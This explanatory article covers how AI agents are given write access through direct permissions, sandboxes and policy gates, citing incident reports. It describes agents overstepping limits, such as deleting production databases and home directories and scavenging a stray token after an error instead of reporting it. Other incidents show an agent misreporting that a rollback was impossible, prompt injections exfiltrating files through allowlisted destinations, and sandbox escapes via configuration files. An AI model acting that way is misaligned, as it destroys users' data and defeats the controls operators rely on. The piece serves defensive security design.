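# Letting AI agents take write actions: direct permissions, sandboxes and deterministic escalation

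## Write actions, sandboxes and permissions: the background

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. The most widely used wording comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) that such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program that takes a fixed set of arguments and performs an action such as searching a database, sending an email or running a command.

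The model only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software around it turns that text into actions. A program called the runtime gathers the agent's instructions and the user's message into a list and passes the list to the model. If the model's reply is formatted as a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the list and calls the model again, until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its step limit. Every effect an agent has on the world therefore passes through ordinary software, which can block it.

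Many tool calls only read data. A write action changes state outside the agent's own working copy, such as by paying someone, deleting a record, sending a message or pushing code to a shared repository. Some write actions cannot be reversed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, drew attention to a small case that ABC News had reported on 10 August. An AI assistant reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal. The agency mentions no attacker in its notice; the assistant did what its user wanted in a way the user had not approved.

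### One refund agent, three arrangements

Suppose a shop has an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, checks the complaint against the shop's returns policy and decides how much to refund. To issue the refund, some program then has to present a credential, which is a secret, such as a key or token, that the payment company accepts as proof that the request comes from the shop.

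Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a dishonest customer could add a line to the complaint that reads like an order from the shop's manager. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this is harder to fix than SQL injection, a similar attack in which a database runs input data as a command. Engineers fixed SQL injection by making databases keep data and commands separate. A language model has no such separation, because it takes in everything as a single text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away entirely, and that designers should treat an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools as the worst case.

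The shop can set up refunds in at least three ways. With direct permissions, the agent holds the payment credential and issues the refund itself. The prompt may tell it never to refund more than the customer paid, but Pirch and colleagues treat such text as guidance, since only the model applies it and later text can override it. The blast radius, the most damage the agent could do with its access, depends on what the credential permits. If the credential can pay out any amount, the blast radius is the entire balance of the shop's account.

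The second arrangement uses a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the agent's code can reach. The operating system or a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) enforces the limits. The shop gives the sandboxed agent copies of the complaint and the order, but no credential and no way to reach the payment company. The agent can only draft a refund request that states the order, the amount and the reason. An employee reads the draft and makes the payment. Injected text can still produce a misleading draft, and a hurried employee may act on it. The larger drawback is that every refund takes up an employee's time, which is much of what the shop hoped to save.

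Deterministic escalation keeps the sandbox but uses fixed code for the employee's routine checks. The agent submits a request with an order number, an amount and a reason. Outside the sandbox, a gate checks the request against the shop's written rules, called the policy, and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor, which holds the credential, then carries out what the gate has allowed. The sandbox can connect only to destinations on its allowlist, which includes the gate but not the payment company. "Deterministic" means that the same request, checked against the same records, always gets the same answer. "Deterministic escalation" is not an established term; builders use the terms safe outputs (GitHub), gateways (Amazon Web Services), brokers or policy layers.

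The main argument for putting the control outside the agent comes from *Agent Safety is a Box* by Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services. People want agents because they are flexible, and a control inside the agent has to reduce that flexibility. If fixed code outside the agent guarantees that no refund exceeds the purchase price, a shop can work out its exposure without knowing what text the agent has read. Brooker limits the claim mostly to what agents do. A gate on refunds doesn't control what the agent promises a customer in writing, unless outgoing messages also pass through a gate.

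| | Direct permissions | Sealed sandbox, drafts only | Deterministic escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of the payment credential | The agent | An employee | The executor |
| What the agent's code can reach | The payment company, and whatever else its machine can reach | Its working files | Its working files and the gate |
| Who decides on a refund | The model | An employee | The gate, or a person for referred cases |
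| Worst payment an injected instruction can cause | Anything the credential permits | One that an employee makes on a false draft | Anything the policy allows, plus referred cases a person wrongly approves |

### What the agent can reach, what it may do, and who decides

Discussions of agent safety often conflate three questions. The first is which files and network addresses the agent can reach, which a sandbox determines. The second is which operations the agent may perform on the things it reaches, and in what amounts. For example, it may be allowed to read an order but not alter it. The third is whether the model, a fixed rule or a person decides on a particular action.

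*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, distinguishes the boundary around an agent from the moments when it must ask for approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has one setting for each. The slides also show that a rule barring the agent's file-reading tool from a folder does not stop a separate program that the agent starts from opening that folder. Only a limit in the operating system does. Within permissions, Brooker distinguishes which tools an agent has from what it may do with each one.

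In the shop, answering one question doesn't answer the others. A sandbox that holds the payment key and can reach only the payment company is very narrow, but an agent inside it could still refund every order the shop has taken. Asking an employee to click "approve" changes who decides, but the agent can still reach the same systems.

"Escalation" is also ambiguous, with three senses in this field. In deterministic escalation, the agent passes a request to fixed code. In customer service, escalating a case means passing it to a person, which is also what a gate does with requests its rules do not settle. In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining access that one was not given. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, names privilege escalation among the risks of agents in a bulletin on guidance it issued with five partner agencies. Product language mixes the senses. Zed, which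 makes a code editor, tells users that a sandboxed agent can ask to "temporarily escalate their privileges", which means that a person decides and, if they approve, the agent's own access grows. Under deterministic escalation, the refund agent's access never grows, and it has no credential however many refunds are approved.

### Four older ideas

In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers had to protect shared computers that ran programs for people who did not trust one another. They worked out most of the ideas about sandboxes and permissions that agent builders now use.

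*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, two of which matter most here. Least privilege holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit afterwards. Complete mediation holds that the system must check every access to every object for authority, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. If the refund agent's job is to judge complaints, it should hold no payment key under least privilege, and complete mediation requires a fresh check even when it retries a failed refund. The paper also describes a "protected subsystem", which has the same structure as a gate and executor.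 Only the subsystem's own procedures can access its data, and outside programs can call those procedures only at designated entry points.

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) assumed that one of those people was hostile and could run his own programs on the machine. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorized references. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson applied these conditions to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and the supervisor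 mostly ran with that check suspended. The monitor was therefore not always invoked. Even if the supervisor counted as the monitor, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. On tampering, Anderson pointed to the teams that had already broken into the system.

The third idea comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write in its home directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records. Hardy argued that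 the compiler was acting for both the user and the company, and could not specify whose authority it was using for which file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it.

A refund agent with direct permissions is in the same position as the compiler, because it reads the customer's words while holding the shop's authority to pay refunds. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because the classical confused deputy problem can be fixed and this one may not be fixable. Taking the authority away from the agent does not by itself solve the problem, since an executor that pays out on any order the agent names is also a confused deputy. Brooker warns in a footnote that tools need protection against this. The gate has to learn from the shop's own login system which customer is writing, and refuse refunds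 on orders that belong to anyone else. David C also passes on a rule of thumb that Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at in an online exchange, under which a model that processes a party's text drops to that party's privileges. A customer can request a refund but not grant one, so under this rule the agent reading the customer's message should only be able to request one.

The closest precedent for deterministic escalation comes from bookkeeping. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses care mainly about keeping their records correct, whereas armies care mainly about who can read information. Under their rule, everyone, however senior, must change important records through certified procedures, and the computer keeps a list of which person may run which procedure on which records. A procedure that accepts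 outside input must turn any input into a valid change or reject it. Clark and Wilson also separated duties. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it, and a firm splits a purchase so that different people order the goods, record their delivery and authorize payment.

In this reading, the agent's request is outside input and the executor is a certified procedure. *Provable Authority* (2026) applies the same tradition to transactions that agents make, and *L3M* (2026) draws on it to bar any party that can author an effect from also authorizing it. Separation of duties protects a firm because two employees seldom conspire, but two models that read the same injected text might well fail together. This is a reason to have fixed code do the authorizing.

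### What "fully secure" would have to mean

Anderson's conditions make "fully secure" a claim that someone can check. For the shop, it would have to mean that no refund goes out against the policy, whatever text the agent produces. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) find that rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's conditions, while agents by default run with all the authority of the user who started them.

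A gate can satisfy the condition that the system always invokes it only if the agent has no other way to act. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states explicitly that isolation completes the mediation, so the gate and the sandbox depend on each other. *Causality Laundering* (2026) argues that its own checking program meets all three conditions, but its argument for complete mediation assumes a deployment in which every tool call has to pass through that program. In a real installation, someone has to check whether this is true. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that puts the checks in an operating system's kernel, first claimed to mediate all 123 paths. A count on the running system in July 2026 found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated, and the claim was then withdrawn. Mediation did hold for the functions and tools that the design offers to agents; at least six of the gaps were at a lower level,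 in direct calls to the operating system.

Protection against tampering requires the gate, the policy and the credential to sit where the agent's code cannot write, so it also depends on the sandbox.

Smallness refers to the size of the trusted computing base, which is all the code that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Under direct permissions, that code includes the model, and nobody knows how to analyze a large language model completely. Deterministic escalation removes the model but leaves the sandbox, the gate, the policy, the executor and the order records that the gate consults, which is still a lot of software. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gate with mathematical proofs for its core, but the compiler and runtime must still be trusted. Even if the gate follows its rule exactly, a compromised directory can give it a wrong address.

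Testing alone cannot show that a system is secure. Anderson observed that if hired attackers break in, they have found a flaw, but if they fail, the system's security is still unknown. A claim of full security needs an argument about the code as well as a clean test result.

The claim would also be narrower than it sounds, because Anderson excluded user identification, physical security, communications and faulty hardware from the concept. *Agenra* adds that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote into the policy. If a customer falsely reports a cracked kettle on an order that qualifies for a refund, a gate that meets all of Anderson's conditions will allow the refund.

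## Giving the agent direct permissions

An agent with direct permissions either inherits the rights of the person who starts it or has an account of its own.

### Inherited rights and separate accounts

Coding agents on a developer's computer usually inherit the developer's permissions. The agent runs under the developer's login, so it can open any file the developer can open and use any key stored on the computer. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, says that a cloud service does not distinguish an agent's call from the engineer's. If the account has sufficient permissions, the service carries out the call.

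If the agent has its own account, an administrator can give it fewer rights than any employee has, identify its actions in the logs, and cancel its access without locking anyone out. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, falls between having a separate account and using the user's full permissions. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine where the agent's code runs gets a token with reduced rights for that session. Revoking the token doesn't affect the user's access. Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and suggests the answer may be a mix of the two.

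Either way, the target system checks only whether this identity may perform this operation on this resource. According to TianPan.co's *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model*, engineers designed such checks for people, assuming that whoever holds a credential understands the consequences of using it. A database administrator may have the right to delete every table and never do so. The check ignores the reason for a call, so it treats a deletion the user asked for the same as one caused by injected text or the agent's own mistake.

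### The case for direct permissions

Direct permissions need no gate or separate policy, and they let the agent do anything its account allows, including things nobody anticipated during setup. This flexibility is valuable for repairs and investigations. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, which it would have immediately rejected a year earlier. It reports that its developers are more productive as a result, though it gives no figure. It also argues that the benefits lost by withholding access grow as agents take on work that used to need a whole team.

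Restrictions can also block legitimate work. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that Codex's standard settings, which cut off the network, stop tasks such as downloading the libraries a program depends on. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that until April 2026, Codex users had to choose between a default mode with frequent approval prompts and a Full Access mode without them. Some users understandably chose Full Access to avoid the prompts.

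Octopus Deploy, which makes software deployment tools, makes a different argument based on the distinction between local and shared agents. A local agent is a general assistant that one developer has set up on their own machine with various tools and personal credentials. Octopus agrees that it belongs in a sandbox. A shared agent does one job for many people, and a team tests and deploys it like any other service. The model only produces text, so it needs little confinement. Its tools carry out the actions, and they are typically web services, which companies already know how to secure. Octopus concludes that the term "sandbox" has little meaning for shared agents.

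The refund agent is a shared agent. If its only tool is a service that accepts an order number and an amount, the agent cannot read the shop's files or alter its database, whatever a customer writes, and the shop doesn't need to build a sandbox to get that protection. The safety of the refunds then depends on the service. If the service forwards any amount to the payment company, a misled model can still empty the account. If it holds the payment key and checks each request against the order first, it is in effect a gate and an executor. Octopus's argument therefore supports narrow tools more than it supports giving an agent the payment key. Octopus also sets aside the risk that an agent's words mislead someone, because people don't usually read a shared agent's output, but customers do read what the refund agent writes.

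The people who issue an agent's credential can limit its scope, meaning the operations and resources it covers. They can also make it short-lived, so that it expires by itself instead of working until someone cancels it, as a standing credential does. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to production, the live system that customers use. According to TianPan.co, GitHub's coding agent can push code only to branches with its own prefix, never to the main branch. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available while the environment is being set up and removes them before the agent starts.

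These choices greatly affect the blast radius. Suppose the shop has $200,000 in its payment account and 2,000 orders still eligible for refunds, worth $40 each on average. Suppose also that the payment company rejects any refund larger than the original payment.

| What the agent holds | Most it could pay out | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's login, inherited | $200,000 | Anything else the owner can do, such as changing the shop's bank details |
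| A standing key for refunds only | $80,000 | A thief can use the key until someone cancels it |
| A read-only key | Nothing | Customer records could leak |
| A ten-minute token for one order | The price of that order | Another program must choose the order and issue the token |

The one-order token is the safest way to let the agent pay refunds itself. But the program that issues it has to determine which order the customer may claim a refund for, so it already does part of what a gate would do.

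### Destructive calls with valid credentials

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a platform on which people build apps by describing what they want. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to production. According to SaaStr, the instructions that the agent did not follow included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent had direct access to production while it was building the app because the development and live versions shared one database, which SaaStr's team had never imagined. The agent's credential therefore covered every destructive command, a detail that most retellings leave out, according to TianPan.co.

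The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin then recovered the data manually. When questioned, the agent said it had panicked. That explanation deserves as much caution as the claim about the rollback. A model generates an account of its own conduct in the same way as any other reply, so a log is better evidence of what it did.

A credential without write access to production would have prevented the loss. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced that Replit would automatically separate the two databases "to prevent this categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. When a user publishes an update that changes the database's structure, the platform applies the change only after the user approves it.

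The facts of the second case are disputed. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, an Amazon Web Services tool that shows customers their spending, failed in one region. Several anonymous employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour outage. By their account, relayed in Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro was working autonomously when it ran into a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. But it had its operator's permissions, and a human error had made those broader than expected, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*.

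Amazon rejects the headline and attributes what it calls an extremely limited event to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It argues that the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption. In its statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment.

In both accounts, a role allowed more than anyone intended, and they differ more over blame. Amazon is right that a careless script with that role could have done the same damage. Docker replies that an experienced engineer would have been unlikely to tear down a production service over a small bug, and that an agent acts too quickly for a colleague to object. The point about speed is fair, but Docker's step-by-step retelling, which even includes the engineer's prompt, goes well beyond what Amazon has confirmed. Docker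 also connects the outage to failures of Amazon's online shop in March 2026. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI tools, and that AI did not cause it.

If the press account is right, Amazon could have prevented the outage by giving Kiro a role that couldn't delete production environments, or by making the production system itself require a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

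In the third case, Codex users reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's newest model, had deleted their files. Matt Shumer, who runs the company OthersideAI, lost most of the home directory on a Mac during a cleanup task, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. A home directory holds a user's personal files, and programs find it through a setting called HOME. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the model had tried to point HOME to a temporary folder and mistakenly deleted the real home directory.

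The agent had all of its user's permissions. Sottiaux wrote that the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox and no auto-review (a check of risky actions by a second model). Vaughan (2026) says in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that every reported deletion happened in that mode. Neither says how many people were using each mode, so a deletion rate can't be calculated from the reports. OpenAI called such incidents extremely rare, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

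Under the standard settings that OpenAI describes, the sandbox lets Codex write only inside the current project's folder, so the operating system would have blocked the deletion of a home directory. Those settings also block network access, which could have helped Bruno Lemos, a developer who, by Vaughan's account, lost a production database when the model ran destructive tests unprompted.

By August, OpenAI had told Codex not to reuse settings such as HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions and added safety training, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. Renascence adds that OpenAI closed off a way for users to switch on full access by accident. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks.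 Such training makes accidents rarer, but an agent with full access can still delete everything its user can. The problem isn't limited to OpenAI. In August, Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory while the developer was testing safeguards against deletion, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

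### A malicious prompt from a trusted user

In all three cases the agent made a mistake while trying to do its job. By contrast, Anthropic describes an exercise from February 2026 in which the agent followed its instructions exactly. A researcher on an internal red team, a group that attacks its own company to find weaknesses, sent an employee an ordinary-looking email asking for help with a task. The email came with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file with the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 runs.

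All the runs used the same prompt, so the figure shows how reliably that prompt worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general. It is still far higher than the rate for attacks hidden in web pages and files. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. Anthropic attributes the difference to the source of the text. Its defenses inside the model check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the malicious instruction. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

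Anthropic concludes that only the agent's environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking the outgoing connection or by keeping the credentials file out of reach. A credential that expired within minutes would at least have been less useful to the thief.

### Why an instruction is not a boundary

Lemkin's freeze was text that the model read. The database had no record of it and would have accepted the same deletion from anyone with the same credential. An instruction such as "Do not touch production" may change what an agent attempts, but blocking the attempt requires a change to the credential or the target system.

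Agents also have to interpret their instructions. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 tended to assume "that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". In one internal case, a user asked it to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3, and it deleted 5, 6 and 7. A credential that works only on machines 1, 2 and 3 would block this, whereas a prohibition would have to anticipate everything the agent might delete by mistake. OpenAI also found that telling the model to be especially persistent made it more likely to take destructive actions instead of asking, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

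An agent can break an instruction while appearing to follow it. In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes what happened next, based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The agent was clearing out a test copy that contained 614 special folders, which looked ordinary but pointed to the originals elsewhere on the disk. The cleanup removed about 55,550 files, 48,218 of them from the live working environment. If the agent's account had only had read access to the originals, the deletions would have failed whatever route the commands took.

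Developers still have reason to write careful instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company deployed earlier models with extra prompting to stop them from overwriting users' data, and trained GPT-5.6 to manage without it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below its predecessor on avoiding overwrites, but matched it on a measure that also required finishing the task. Prompting and training both affect how often an agent goes wrong, but they don't limit how much it can destroy when it does.

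### How rights accumulate

A team that gives an agent narrow permissions at first may not keep them narrow. If the agent lacks a permission it needs, the task fails and somebody complains the same day, but nobody notices an unneeded permission until something goes wrong. So a role drifts toward the sum of everything the agent has ever needed, as TianPan.co puts it. After Replit separated its development and production databases, a user started a forum thread titled *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*. The user acknowledged the good reasons for the change, but called the result "a little annoying" and asked for a way to go back to the old setup. Another user suggested pointing the live app at the development database, which would have restored the arrangement that Lemkin had.

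An agent can also gain permissions from credentials left in files, so an administrator working out what it can do has to count every credential it can read as well as the ones it was meant to have. *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (Vaughan, 2026) summarizes a security firm's reconstruction of one such case. In April 2026, an agent working for a company called PocketOS ran into a credential error in staging, the test copy of a live system. Instead of reporting the error, it searched the code for another way in and found a token for Railway, the company that hosted the system. Someone had created the token to manage domain names and left it in a file, but it carried unrestricted authority, and the agent used it to delete a database. Railway restored the data from internal backups that it did not advertise as part of its standard service. Octopus Deploy has seen a local agent do something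 similar, taking credentials from a system file to upload a document.

Short-lived credentials solve part of this, because if a token expires with its task, another agent can't find it in a file months later and use it. But expiry does little to prevent a destructive call while the token is valid. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and Claude Code removed the 48,000 files in under two minutes, so a token valid for ten minutes would have allowed both. A narrower scope would have helped, but a scope can only be as narrow as the target system's settings allow. For example, a payment company may let the shop restrict a key to refunds below a certain amount, but it can't apply the shop's returns policy because it has no record of who complained about a cracked kettle.

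## Confining the agent in a sandbox

Unlike a narrow credential, which limits an agent at one service, a sandbox limits what the agent can do from the machine where its code runs, whatever credentials it finds there. A sandbox with no connection to Railway would have prevented the PocketOS agent from using the forgotten token.

### How the limits work

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can deny the request. When Codex runs a command, the operating system starts it with reduced permissions, and OpenAI says that every program the command starts has the same restrictions. If the agent writes a script that launches another program to delete files, that program can delete only the files the script could.

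Agent software can also check a command before running it. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's red team, considers such checks insufficient. Once a command starts, the agent software cannot see or control the programs that the command launches, so an attacker can use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. Coding agents routinely write and run throwaway scripts, which gives attackers many opportunities to do this.

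Sandboxes differ in how much of the machine they share with the user. The lightest kind uses rules built into the operating system. Codex, Claude Code and Zed use Apple's Seatbelt on macOS and a tool called Bubblewrap on Linux, which gives a program a restricted view of the file system. A container has its own files and processes but usually shares the host computer's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let code out. A virtual machine starts more slowly but has its own kernel. Code that takes complete control of the virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that runs it. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, and Anthropic says two of them would survive such a takeover because they work outside the virtual machine's kernel.

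The simplest network rule is to allow no connections. Otherwise, the sandbox sends traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against an allowlist before forwarding anything. This check is imperfect because whoever controls a domain name can change the numerical address it points to. Codex looks up the address first and blocks names that lead to private networks. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends additional controls at a lower layer if attackers might control the lookups.

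### What Codex and Claude can reach by default

Codex's default settings restrict writes and block network access, but they let it read files almost anywhere on a developer's computer. Codex can write in the project folder and in temporary folders, but a few folders inside the project stay read-only, including those that hold Git's records of code versions and Codex's settings for the project.

Anthropic uses three sandbox designs because its products have different users. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last for one session. Claude Code works on the developer's own machine. It originally required approval for every write, command and connection, but Anthropic later added a sandbox, which cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic does not expect the office workers who use Cowork to judge a technical command,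 so Cowork's virtual machine can access only the folder they select and Claude's own settings folder. Cowork can make a folder read-only, allow changes to it, or allow changes but not deletions.

| | Codex on a user's computer | claude.ai | Claude Code's sandbox | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Operating-system rules | Container on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system rules, off until the user turns them on | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
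| Files the agent's code can change | Project and temporary folders | Temporary session files | Project and temporary folders | The selected folder, depending on its setting |
| Files it can read | Almost all | Session files | Most, including stored credentials | The selected folder |
| What remains exposed | The project, and readable files if someone opens the network | The session's files and any connected services | The project, and whatever tools outside the sandbox can reach | The selected folder and any connected services |

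Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands, the text commands that Claude runs on the machine, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Claude's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, and local MCP servers, which are programs that supply the agent with extra tools, have the user's full access. Because rules for the file-reading tool don't apply to separate programs, and the sandbox's rules don't apply to that tool, a user who wants to keep Claude out of a folder has to set both.

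The designs also differ in whether anything can exempt a command from the sandbox. Claude Code has a process outside the sandbox that decides, command by command, whether to enforce it. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command unconfined. The first version of Cowork had no such process because the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside, a change that it says had minimal effect on security. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. Users and administrators now have to judge those servers as they would any other software they install.

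### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three sandbox controls mandatory. The first blocks network connections except to known destinations, so that an attacker can't receive stolen data or control the machine remotely. The second blocks writes outside the project folder, where the system runs some files automatically. The third blocks writes to configuration files everywhere, even inside the project, because commands in those files often run outside the sandbox. A person may approve exceptions for connections and for most files outside the project. NVIDIA wants no approval button for changes to configuration files, so the user has to make them by hand.

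Codex's defaults come close to meeting all three. So do Claude Code's for shell commands, once the user has turned the sandbox on.

NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the project but does not make this mandatory, and Codex, Claude Code and Zed all allow such reads. Broad read access is tolerable only while the network is closed. Claude Code's default sandbox would have let a command read the credentials file from Anthropic's February exercise, and only the network rule would have stopped the command from sending the contents out. A user who opens a connection for another purpose therefore risks letting the agent send out any file it can read. NVIDIA also recommends measures that reduce this risk, such as having a program outside the sandbox supply secrets so that the agent never holds them.

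### Every opening becomes part of the boundary

A sandbox with no openings prevents every write action outside it, including the ones the user wants. Anthropic says that the claude.ai container keeps potential damage to a minimum but limits what Claude can do just as much, with no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files. The refund agent in a sealed sandbox can only write drafts. For either agent to do more, someone has to add a shared folder, a permitted network address or a connection to another service, and then secure whatever the agent can reach through it.

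Sometimes a sandbox needs network access only before the agent starts. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase downloads the libraries a project needs, and the agent then works offline. This suits tasks where people can prepare what the agent needs in advance. It would not work for refunds, because the shop cannot know what to pay before the agent has read the complaint.

Exceptions to the sandbox also tend to persist. Zed's *Sandboxing* says that users can approve access for one action, for the rest of a conversation or permanently. NVIDIA instead wants a new approval each time an action would breach the isolation. It also warns that people who see too many prompts stop reading them, so its own advice could backfire if exceptions are common. To reduce the prompts, it recommends letting the agent work freely inside the project, allowing a short list of specific exceptions for known needs,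 and having the company set a ban on access to critical files that no user can override. Only the remaining requests go to a person for approval.

### Files that trusted programs run later

A sandbox limits programs that the agent starts. It has no effect on a program that the user starts later, even if that program runs something the agent wrote.

Zed's documentation gives several examples. Some of an editor's helper programs run parts of the project to analyze code as the user types. A developer who builds the project from an ordinary terminal runs whatever is in the build script, including lines the agent added. In both cases the agent only wrote a file in a folder where it was allowed to write, and a program with the user's full permissions then ran the code. Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, wrote in SC Media that the company's researchers had presented seven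 sandbox escapes in popular coding tools, all involving trusted software outside the sandbox. Karliner concludes that the boundary has to include every system that acts on the agent's output.

Configuration files carry the most risk because programs load them automatically. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code ran code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a downloaded project included its own settings file. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran commands in it before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user has accepted the folder.

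GitLab, a software development platform, has a similar weak point in its agent service. A project's configuration file can include a setup script, which runs outside the sandbox and can access the tokens of whoever started the job. GitLab warns that anyone who can edit the file can influence what runs in a colleague's environment. The service reads the file only from the project's default branch, so a proposed change has no effect until it is merged, and a person should review it before then.

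Several remedies can be combined. Codex and Zed keep Git's records read-only, and Zed does so even if the user approves broader write access. Zed also advises users to turn off helpers that execute project code and to read the agent's changes before committing them. NVIDIA would run the whole editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox. None of these fully solves the problem for a coding agent, because people eventually want to run its code outside the sandbox.

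### Allowed destinations that do more than expected

Cowork cannot function without contacting Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist includes them. A third party disclosed to Anthropic that an attacker could use this to get files out. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the allowlist.

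Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that destination. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations. Its fix was a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic only if the request carries the session token issued to that machine. The check has to happen inside the machine because, on Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's program.

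In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used a similar opening to attack another company. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified vulnerability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was the main driver of the incident. The agents had separate sandboxes without internet access, but they could all reach the same package repository, an internal server that supplied software libraries.

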